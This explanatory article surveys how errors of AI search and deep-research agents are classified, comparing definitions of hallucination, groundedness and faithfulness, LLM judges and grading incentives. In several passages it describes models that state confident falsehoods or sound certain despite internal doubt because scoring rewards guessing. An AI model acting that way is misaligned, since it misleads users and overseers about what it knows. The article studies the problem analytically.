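# Classifying the errors of AI search and deep-research agents, and defining hallucination and groundedness

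## How search and deep-research agents work, and how their answers are checked

A search agent is a large language model with access to a search engine. It runs searches and reads web pages over several steps until it has a specific answer. A deep-research agent uses the same tools to gather many sources and write a long report with citations. OpenAI released one in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a tool that draws on hundreds of online sources, takes 5 to 30 minutes and cites specific sentences or passages. OpenAI also warns that the tool can sometimes "hallucinate facts".

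Since late 2025, people who build or study search and deep-research agents have published several competing lists of the agents' errors, or taxonomies. These taxonomies use the same words for different things. "Hallucination" is used least consistently, followed closely by "groundedness". Most of the confusion starts with what an agent does between the question and the report, and with what a checker does afterwards.

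### One run, from question to citations

A search or deep-research agent works in a loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. After each search or fetch, the model adds the result to what it has seen so far and picks the next action. Retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique, instead fetches the passages most similar to the question and has the model answer from those.

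Research agents usually make a plan before they search. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product whose lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, because the model can hold only about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once and the system cuts off anything beyond that. The lead agent then gives parts of the work to subagents, which search at the same time. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes this parallel planning from sequential planning, where each sub-question depends on the answer to the last. For example, "Who was mayor when the factory opened?" requires sequential planning because the agent needs the opening date before it can look up the mayor.

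A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. Opening a page is a separate action, and agents usually open far fewer pages than they run searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested six agents on 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The median run made 14 to 33 searches and opened one to three pages, depending on the agent. Each search returned five results with snippets of up to a few hundred words, so these agents saw most of their sources only as snippets.

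Runs can be long. Yu and colleagues counted an average of 42 to 62 steps per task for one model across four sets of questions. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, reports that deep-research agents in training often make hundreds of searches in a single attempt at a question. By then the early pages are far back in the model's working text, or gone, so the agent needs notes. *DAGent* (2026) describes a deep-research agent whose prompt has the model keep a running "fact sheet" of key facts, figures and dates with their sources. Anthropic's subagents condense what they find and send the result to the lead agent. Errors can easily enter such notes. If the notes leave out the date of an old figure, the model that writes the report can't tell that the figure is old unless it goes back to the page. The carrying of an early mistake into later steps is called propagation.

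The agent must then decide when to stop searching. The *DAGent* prompt requires the model to pause before writing, go through a checklist, and return to searching if the evidence for any item is weak. Other runs end because they hit a limit. Liu and Zhu capped theirs at 128 turns or 150 minutes, and one of the six agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its runs without any answer, mostly because its working text exceeded the length limit. In runs with right answers, the agents found their evidence early and stopped soon after, but they went on much longer in runs with wrong answers and found little more.

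Writing and citing come last, and they can be separate steps. In Anthropic's system, a different agent adds the citations after the report is written, by going through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. A citation added this way points to a document where readers can check the sentence, but that document may not be where the sentence came from.

The trajectory is the record of all this, from the plan through every search, page and note to the final answer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of automatic graders, represents the research part as a sequence of triples, each containing a piece of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response. Such records help explain failures. When users complained that agents were missing obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing.

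Researchers have not agreed on how to divide an agent's run into stages. Shi and colleagues use query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. A second survey with the same short title, *Deep Research* (2025), uses planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. A mistake in the agent's notes fits under memory management in the first scheme but has no obvious place in the second. Two lists that sort errors by stage can therefore differ even when they cover the same errors.

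### Finding a fact and writing a report

A search agent's answer can be checked directly against a reference answer. Yu and colleagues count a run as successful when the two match, allowing for aliases and formatting. A bad run can still produce a right answer, which is one reason they also read trajectories. Search also usually takes less work than deep research. Anthropic's guideline is one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

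A report has no single correct text to match. Yu and colleagues follow the DeepResearch Bench benchmark, which scores reports on coverage, depth of analysis, instruction-following and readability. It separately measures the share of citations that support their claims and the number of supported citations. A report can do well on most of these measures and still contain a dozen errors that are slow to find. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), a study of how to check such reports, a single report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and one hard statement could take hours to check. Even PhD-level annotators were slower and made more mistakes when the report was in a specialism neighbouring their own.

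### Claims, and what to check them against

To check an answer, people or programs first break it into claims, which are statements small enough to judge true or false, supported or unsupported. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system for automated exploration, defines a verifiable claim as any sentence or clause that contains a specific fact, such as a quantity, date, named entity or event. *DeepFact* uses whole sentences. "It opened in 2019 and employs 640 people" may therefore be two claims in *Nomad* but is one in *DeepFact*, which can change the percentage of claims found to be true or supported.

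A checker's evidence set is the pages it compares a claim with. This can be the cited page, everything the agent retrieved, or the whole web. In *Nomad*, the judge sees only the claim and the content of the cited source, and one supporting citation is enough for the claim to count as supported. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) argues that this kind of check tests whether a page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and that it misses sentences without citations. Its own checker instead searches the web for evidence on each statement.

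A judge can check both whether a citation supports a claim and whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing reports, has its judge give one verdict on the citation, using only the evidence originally cited, and another on the fact, using all the evidence available. The judge must not use its own memory or count a page that failed to load as a contradiction.

A claim is false if it is wrong about the world, whatever its sources contain, and unsupported if the chosen evidence set doesn't back it. An unsupported claim may well be true. Groundedness is the usual term for how far an evidence set supports an answer's claims, though authors differ on which set they mean and how to score it. A score's name doesn't reliably show what the checker looked at. For example, the "factual accuracy" item in Anthropic's grading rubric measures whether the claims match the sources.

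### Who does the judging

Because a report can contain hundreds of claims, LLM judges do much of the checking. These are language models that score or label another model's output. Anthropic tried several arrangements and chose a single call to one judge, which returned scores between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail. This arrangement was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement.

*Time to REFLECT* reports less encouraging results. It planted one known error in a copy of each screened run or report and had 14 models score both versions. The best judge scored the clean version higher in less than 55% of cases, whether the planted errors were in reasoning, tool use or the finished report. Ties counted as misses, so in some of these cases the judge scored both versions the same rather than preferring the flawed one. Newer models may do better, but an error rate measured by an LLM judge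 includes the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's.

Human labels are the usual yardstick for judges, and humans disagree too. Annotator agreement is how often independent labellers choose the same label. The raw percentage flatters them. McHugh, writing on the reliability of data collectors, credits the statistician Jacob Cohen with the point that people who don't know the right answer will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two people label 100 claims, each marks 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported, and they give the same label to 90 of the 100:

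Chance agreement = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

Kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If each person had marked half the claims as unsupported, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa drops when one label is rare, so kappas from different studies are not reliably comparable. This is a problem for error taxonomies, because any one category in a long list is likely to be rare. With more than two labellers, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

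Agreement between annotators also depends on the task. Two annotators who checked the planted errors in *Time to REFLECT* reached a high kappa of 0.86. But they were given each error's type and location to confirm, which should be easier than finding and classifying the errors in an unmarked report.

### The plant example

In an invented example, someone asks a deep-research agent when a factory opened and how many people work there now. The agent retrieves two pages. Page A, from the company in 2023, gives the workforce as 900 but doesn't give the opening date. Page B, a newspaper article from 2026, reports that the factory opened in May 2019 and employs 640 people after layoffs. We assume the newspaper is right. The agent's answer contains four claims.

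| Claim in the answer | Citation | Backing in the two pages | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The plant opened in May 2019 | Page A | Page B only | Yes |
| 2. It employs 900 people | Page A | Page A; page B has 640 | No |
| 3. It is the county's largest plant | None | None | Yes |
| 4. It will close in 2028 | None | None | No |

Published definitions of hallucination disagree about cases like these four claims. Claim 4 seems the easiest to call a hallucination. Neither it nor Claim 3 has any support in the retrieved pages, but Claim 3 is true. Claim 2 is false, but the agent copied the number correctly from a real page and cited that page. Claim 1 is true and the agent had evidence for it, but the page it cited doesn't give the opening date.

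### Why the labels matter

Distinguishing these errors matters because they require different repairs to the agent. Claim 1 needs a fix in the citing step. For claim 2, the agent needed to compare dates; more searching would not have helped, because the newer figure was already on page B. A search for supporting evidence might have found some for claim 3 and should have led the agent to remove claim 4.

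Liu and Zhu found the same split in real agents. Two of the six they tested, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered 69.2% and 68.6% of the questions correctly, so they would look equal on a leaderboard. In most of DeepSeek's failures, the search never returned a document sufficient for the answer, but in 52% of Kimi's failures, such a document had appeared in the search results. Among Kimi's failed runs that ended in an answer, the share was about 76%. A single "wrong answer" label would hide that DeepSeek needs better queries and Kimi needs to use its evidence better.

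Labels also affect which product looks safer. If a checker tests only citations, the plant answer has an error rate of 50%, because one of its two cited claims, claim 1, fails. Deleting the citation from claim 1 would lower the rate to zero but make the answer slightly worse for the reader, who would have one fewer citation to check and the same two falsehoods.

Published rates have the same problem, but it is harder to spot. In the plant answer, two of the four claims are false (claims 2 and 4), and two have no backing in anything retrieved (claims 3 and 4). The citation check gave one out of two. All three rates are 50%, but no claim appears in all three counts. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says its tool hallucinates facts and makes incorrect inferences at a "notably lower" rate than existing ChatGPT models on internal tests. It gives neither a number nor a definition, so readers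 can't tell which of the four plant claims would have counted.

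## Theory: what counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" already had several meanings when OpenAI reported a lower rate of it. Researchers have applied it to translations that ignore the original, summaries that add true facts, false statements, and clicks on buttons that don't exist. The newer meanings haven't replaced the older ones, so researchers may count different things in two papers from the same year.

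### How the meaning spread

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a positive meaning because users want programs that sharpen pictures or fill in missing parts to invent plausible detail. Researchers who worked on text borrowed the word for a fault. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) uses it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", a much worse failure than a mistranslated date. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt) also puts hallucinations at the extreme end of translation faults. It studies "detached" output, which has nothing to do with the original sentence, and "oscillatory" output, which repeats itself.

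*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) then broadened the definition for summarization research. Under its definition, a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the source document, even if that part is true. The study used 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by models and one by the journalist. All three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported in 73% to 79% of each model's summaries and in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries.

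Each journalist had written the opening sentence of an article, and such sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so the journalists were presumably not making things up. One correctly gave the year of a London mayoral election as 2016, but the year wasn't in the text, so it counts as a hallucination under this definition. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual.

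Annotators looked up the facts that the models had added from outside the document and found that over 90% were wrong. So in 2020, lack of support was a good sign that a machine-written statement was false. It is probably a weaker sign now, because models know more. Even in that study, the one summarizer first trained on a large body of general text had the largest share of unsupported statements that were true.

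Later models often answered questions without a source document, and "hallucination" came to mean a fluent falsehood. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which is typical of this usage, two annotators checked 500 confident wrong answers from five models against reference answers and labelled 493 of them genuine factual hallucinations. One model had named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, an error that can be called a hallucination without comparing it to a source document.

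With agents, the term "hallucination" came to cover actions as well as statements, so an agent can hallucinate without asserting anything. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRAGE-Bench, an agent benchmark that counts an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful or inappropriate given the task instructions, the history of the run or what the environment shows.

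Researchers know that they use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey, 23 of 24 first authors thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did. The paper also cites an earlier study which found that the share of papers defining the term at all has fallen since 2021, and that about 40% of researchers would rather say "fabrication". Others prefer "confabulation", a clinical word for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive.

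Labellers can't rely on common sense either. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to detect hallucinations, concluded that people disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and that hallucination comes in degrees. The best systems misclassified one item in six, and did about as well as random guessing on the ambiguous items.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

The most common subdivision, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, has changed its meaning too.

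Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source document, and extrinsic if it adds material from outside it. One article in their study mentions Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London, and a model's summary called him a "former London mayor". They labelled this intrinsic because the model had recombined material from the article.

Ji and colleagues instead classify hallucinations by whether they contradict the source. A hallucination is intrinsic if it does, as when an article dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. It is extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, in which case it may well be true. Ji and colleagues present this scheme as following earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but the two schemes give different results. The article about Khan neither supported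 nor contradicted the claim that he had been mayor, so "former London mayor" becomes extrinsic.

A third version of the distinction no longer counts true statements as extrinsic hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt, such as a wrong count of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", and "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines the two terms in nearly the same way.

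Claim 3 of the plant answer, that the plant is the county's largest, is true but appears on neither page. It is an extrinsic hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definition, but not under Kalai and colleagues' unless the training data contradict it. An "extrinsic hallucination rate" could therefore mean a rate of unsupported claims or a rate of false ones.

Ji and colleagues use a clearer pair of terms. They call output faithful if it agrees with the source, and factual if it agrees with the world. But they note that some authors check "factuality" against the source document, which makes the two words synonyms again. The source also changes with the task. It can be an article, a table, the earlier turns of a conversation or, in question answering, world knowledge in general. Taken literally, faithfulness can give odd results. When a model recites a real person's email address from its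 training data, Ji and colleagues count that as a hallucination because the address wasn't in the input. Most people would call it a privacy leak, which is a problem because the address is correct.

### A framework for all of them

Liu and colleagues try to bring all of these meanings under one definition. They argue that anyone who labels a hallucination is comparing the output with something, and that much of the confusion comes from not saying what. An evaluator should state three things:

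- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a document, a database, the code of a web page or the real world. Formally W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is a set of rules for which states and histories can go together.
- The view, V, is the part of W that the model has access to for a given input x.
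- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when sources disagree. An example is "the database overrides the text in the prompt".

The evaluator then splits the output y into its claims, C(y). A truth function assigns each claim c one of three values, given W and P:

T(x, c) = true, false or unknown

The definition itself is a single rule:

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

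One false claim is enough. Unknown claims never are, however many there may be.

Liu and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a model reads a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on question answering might not, because it is true. In the framework's terms, the two are using different worlds and policies. If W is the passage, and the passage overrides outside knowledge, the reply is false and the model hallucinated. If W is the real world, the reply is true, and "221B Baker Street" would be the hallucination.

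The puzzle can be solved without V, which doesn't appear in the rule at all. Another of their examples has a model name Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The model had no documents, so V was empty, but the answer is a hallucination all the same. V helps to explain why a model went wrong, and leaves the label unchanged. (The formal definitions are a little untidy here. They have P reconcile the sources within V, which would leave P with nothing to do in the Nobel example.)

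In the web-button example, an agent is asked to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has fields for a card number and security code, a button labelled "Confirm Payment" and another labelled "Cancel". The agent says it will click the Submit button and issues a click on an element called "submit-btn". W is the page's code, together with the instructions and history, and R includes the rule that the page has exactly the interactive elements in its code. V is the code as the agent receives it. Under P, the code is the truth and the instructions can't override it. The agent's output implies that an element called "submit-btn" exists and that a Submit button is available. Both claims are false, so the agent hallucinated.

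Liu and colleagues use this case to separate hallucination from two other kinds of failure. An agent hallucinates if it has a wrong belief about its environment. If its beliefs are right, it can still make a planning error by picking a bad action, or an instruction-following error by disregarding the goal. On the payment form, an agent makes a planning error if it correctly identifies both buttons but presses "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number. It makes an instruction-following error if it reads the form correctly but starts comparing delivery prices instead.

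This distinction helps with repairs, but it is hard to apply because evaluators see a model's outputs, not its beliefs. Liu and colleagues say that a model that internally registers its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident is making an incentive error, not a world-modeling error. Yet if that model states a wrong date, the output counts as a hallucination under their own rule, which detects false claims whatever their cause.

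### Does the framework cover the older definitions?

Liu and colleagues say that their definition subsumes the earlier ones. It fits the "fluent falsehood" meaning well, with the real world as W. It fits the older, source-based meanings less well, because Maynez and colleagues' definition also covers statements that are merely unsupported. If the source doesn't address such a statement, its natural value is "unknown", and Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations.

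The solution is to declare the source complete, so that anything it leaves out is false. Liu and colleagues do this in their summarization example, where a rule makes a news article about a company's earnings a "complete and authoritative description" of the events. But they never test the rule's effect, because the source in their example supports one claim and, as they read it, contradicts the other two. One of these is the summary's claim that the chief executive praised the company's strong performance. They mark it as a contradiction because the article has her explaining a shortfall, but she could have done both.

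The plant answer shows how much depends on this rule. Its four claims come out as follows under four choices of W and P:

| Claim | Two pages, newer page wins | Two pages, company's page wins | Two pages declared complete, newer page wins | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in May 2019 | True | True | True | True |
| 2. Employs 900 people | False | True | False | False |
| 3. County's largest plant | Unknown | Unknown | False | True |
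| 4. Will close in 2028 | Unknown | Unknown | False | False |
| Does the answer hallucinate? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Without the completeness rule, the evaluator doesn't flag claim 4, although it is invented. If the evaluator also trusts the company over the newspaper, which is reasonable for headcounts, the whole answer passes with two false claims in it. With the rule, which treats the two web pages as complete, the evaluator flags claim 4 but also marks claim 3 as false when it is true.

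Claims like this occur in real audits. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examines 606 cases in which an automatic checker judged a claim refuted. In 284 of them, the claim did contradict the guideline collection. In 235, it was consistent with the collection, and the checker was wrong. The collection didn't directly contradict another 50 claims, which were correct according to an outside source. Those 50 are unknown if the collection is open, false if it is complete, and true if W extends to the outside source. The paper classifies them separately and doesn't count them as hallucinations, which seems right.

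The completeness rule also obscures the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, because it marks both contradicted and unmentioned claims as false. The framework therefore gives the same total that Maynez and colleagues would have counted, but doesn't show how many hallucinations are of each type. An evaluator could recover that breakdown by scoring everything twice, with and without the rule.

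Negative statements are harder to deal with. Suppose neither page mentions a trade union. If we treat whatever the pages omit as false, then "the plant has a union" is false and "the plant has no union" must be true. An agent could write the second sentence with no evidence and pass. Maynez and colleagues would have marked it as a hallucination, so even treating the source as complete doesn't reproduce their definition.

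A better repair is to change the claims and keep the world the same. The evaluator asks whether "the two pages support claim 3" is true, instead of whether claim 3 itself is true. The text of the pages is a complete record of what they contain, so the evaluator can answer no without calling claim 3 false. This works for negative statements too. It also catches the wrong citation in claim 1. That claim is true in every column of the table, but "page A gives the opening date" is false. Liu and colleagues allow this repair, since they let whoever designs the evaluation choose how to extract claims. The drawback is that an evaluator has to attribute claims about sources to sentences that don't cite any.

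Two other older meanings fit badly. An oscillatory translation that repeats one phrase may contain no false claim, or no claim at all, and the same is true of the "nonsensical" text that Ji and colleagues include in their definition. MIRAGE-Bench is a more serious problem, because it counts actions that are unfaithful to the instructions as hallucinations, while Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude instruction-following errors. If they treated every action as implying the claim "this is what the user asked for", that claim would be false whenever an agent didn't follow the instructions, so every instruction-following error would become a hallucination and they would lose the distinction they wanted.

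The rule also applies to whole outputs, so a 300-claim report counts as a hallucination whether it contains one false claim or 200. For long reports, evaluators would do better to count the false claims.

So the framework covers the older definitions only in the sense that an evaluator can usually imitate them with the right settings. It works best as a checklist. Liu and colleagues favour test worlds such as chess, where a program has access to every fact about the board, so W is complete. They accept that no complete W exists for open questions, and suggest using a bounded, dated source such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. An evaluator who uses a snapshot should state that the test measures consistency with it.

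### The incentive account

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, focus more on what causes hallucinations than on how to define them. They treat a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and argue that models produce them because training and testing reward guessing. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

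The argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with random errors, half and half, and sorts them using the model's own probabilities: whatever the model finds likely enough goes in the "valid" pile. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

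Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_sort is the share of statements that are sorted incorrectly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors (this V is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' view). It is small for a birthday, for example, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. For facts that follow no pattern, sorting is little better than chance, so err_sort can be close to 0.5, which pushes the bound towards 1.

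The bound holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine were graded in this way. They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, then:

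Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, and does better to abstain. They want mainstream benchmarks to use this scoring because they doubt that a few specialized hallucination tests would outweigh all the others.

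Binary grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to turn up a confident answer. Yu and colleagues grade search agents this way, by whether the answer matches the reference answer.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to how people and models judge answers. It argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, that reward models (which stand in for those raters during training) learn this preference, and that LLM judges worsen the problem. If so, adding "I don't know" to a benchmark's marking scheme would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

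Liu and colleagues reply that calibration can't repair a wrong picture of the world. Suppose a payment page has a Submit button, but the agent's picture of the page leaves it out. A well-calibrated agent will say that it isn't sure how to proceed, and the payment still won't go through. That is true, but it isn't an objection to Kalai and colleagues' account. The agent makes no false claim, so by Liu and colleagues' own definition it doesn't hallucinate. It only fails the task, which they treat as distinct from hallucinating. The two papers are compatible, since Liu and colleagues define hallucination and Kalai and colleagues explain why models have an incentive to do it.

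### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether anyone could build a model that never hallucinates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the incentive account alongside a "computability" account by Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. As Cossio explains, Xu and colleagues assume a function f that assigns one correct output to every input, and a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from f's on at least one input. In a proof by diagonalization, they list all the states that a model can reach in training and define f so that each state gives a wrong output for at least one input.

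Kalai and colleagues answer that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else.

Both sides are right, because they define hallucination differently. For Kalai and colleagues, "I don't know" is a valid response. For Xu and colleagues, it counts as a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer, so the cautious question-answering system hallucinates almost constantly. The theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly, as most people would expect, but it doesn't follow that a model must state falsehoods.

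### Confident errors and admitted doubt

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues defined a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes wrong responses that express doubt. They divide hallucinations into two kinds by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings, but no added information. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation", a term many people use more broadly for hallucinations in general.

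They tried this on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions and no access to search. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% involved expressed doubt. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed doubt rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

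Most of the errors where the model lacked the knowledge appear to turn into admissions of ignorance when the model is allowed to abstain, which supports the incentive account, at least for those errors. But the labels are looser than the definition. A question counts as "expressed doubt" if the model never got it right and voiced doubt under at least one of the test conditions. The model may still have given a confident wrong answer to the question as first asked, so a user who asked once in the ordinary way may have got the falsehood. The result shows that the model can be brought to admit its ignorance under some condition. It also shows that inviting the model to abstain did nothing for the largest group of errors, where the model could have answered correctly.

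In the study, seven uncertainty-based hallucination detectors gave their highest average scores to responses in the "expressed doubt" group, which aren't hallucinations under this definition. When the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations.

The rephrasing test would need some care when applied to search and deep-research agents. Kim and colleagues chose questions without search so that the model could answer only from memory. In the plant answer, claim 2 came from page A. Rephrasing the question might lead the agent to page B and the right number, but that would be better evidence about its searches than about what the model knows.

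## Theory: what counts as grounded, and how it is computed

Asking whether a page supports a claim is easier than asking whether the model hallucinated, because nobody has to settle first whether the claim is true. But "grounded" is ambiguous too. Someone who calls an answer grounded may be answering any of four questions:

- Does the cited page support the claim?
- Does any page that the agent retrieved support it?
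- Does the evidence on the web as a whole support it?
- Did the model actually rely on the page it cites?

*Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a study of biomedical question answering, uses "reference attribution" for support from a cited source and "contextual grounding" for sticking to the supplied text in general. It notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. An agent that merges several passages without marking the source of each fact may be well grounded in its context but give the reader no page to check.

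*EVis+* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring geoscience data and literature, checked 1,338 quoted passages. It found 92.7% of them somewhere in the collection, and the tool had credited 95.4% of those to the right publication, so 88% of all the quotations were both found and correctly credited. The matching was lenient, since about a quarter of the "quoted" passages shared only 60% to 90% of their wording with the source.

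Finding a quotation in the source doesn't show that it supports the claim. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) treats its "grounding rate", the share of quoted evidence that appears word for word in the source, as proof of traceability but not of support.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support in its framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the statement "According to P, s".

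Annotators have to know what the statement means before applying the test. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked without context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports that, although the listener has to do the subtraction.

Other cases depend more on the listener. One of their examples gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to check is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a listener also has to know that these three films are the trilogy.

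By design, AIS does not measure whether a statement is true, and Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate matter. Support from page A is therefore enough for claim 2 of the plant answer, that the plant employs 900 people, to pass.

Even that is debatable, because AIS defines the meaning of each statement relative to a time. Page A dates from 2023, so a strict listener in 2026 might not agree that "according to page A, the plant employs 900 people". The scores below count page A as support despite its date.

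### From claims to a score

After splitting the answer into claims and choosing an evidence set, most automatic checks judge whether the evidence supports each claim and divide the supported claims by all claims. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for a toolkit that evaluates retrieval-augmented generation, gives the formula as:

Faithfulness = claims supported by the retrieved context / all claims in the answer

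Its example is the answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879", checked against a text that describes him as German-born and gives the date as 14 March. The text supports one of the answer's two claims, so the answer scores 0.5. It would have scored 0 if the checker had treated the sentence as a single unit.

The judge decides how much inference to allow. For example, Ragas gives a full score to the statement that the first Super Bowl took place on 15 January 1967, based on a passage that uses only the game's original name, the First AFL–NFL World Championship Game. The judge has to know that both names refer to the same event.

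*When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), a study of what agents should remember about their users, uses a rubric that explicitly allows some inference. The judge may accept a conclusion that an ordinary reader would draw from several independent signals, but must reject one that is merely plausible or rests on a single weak signal. For example, repeated activities can show that a user enjoys something, but not that the user holds a principle.

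Groundedness is harder to compute when sources conflict. Ragas' formula checks whether a claim can be inferred from the context, but doesn't specify what to do when page A gives 900 employees and page B gives 640. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric* documents a version with three verdicts, in which the context supports the claim, contradicts it, or can't verify it. Claim 2 is both supported and contradicted, so it passes a checker that accepts any supporting page but fails one that also requires that no page contradict it.

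Companies that sell evaluation software also define "faithfulness" and "groundedness" differently. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* treats them as synonyms for the degree to which the retrieved context supports an answer. Future AGI defines faithfulness as the share of claims that the context supports, and groundedness as a yes-or-no verdict on whether it supports all of them. An answer with 99 supported claims out of 100 would score 0.99 for groundedness under Langfuse's definition but fail under Future AGI's. *Time to REFLECT* also has separate labels for faithfulness and groundedness errors.

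LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Faithfulness* uses the same share of supported claims and, according to LatticeFlow, doesn't test factual correctness. Databricks, a cloud data platform, lets customers run the Ragas metric with a judge model of their choice. Ragas also offers a small classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, as an alternative to an LLM judge for comparing claims with the context. Two teams using the same metric name and formula can therefore get different scores for the same answer. None of these definitions would catch the wrong citation in claim 1, because they compare the answer with everything in the context.

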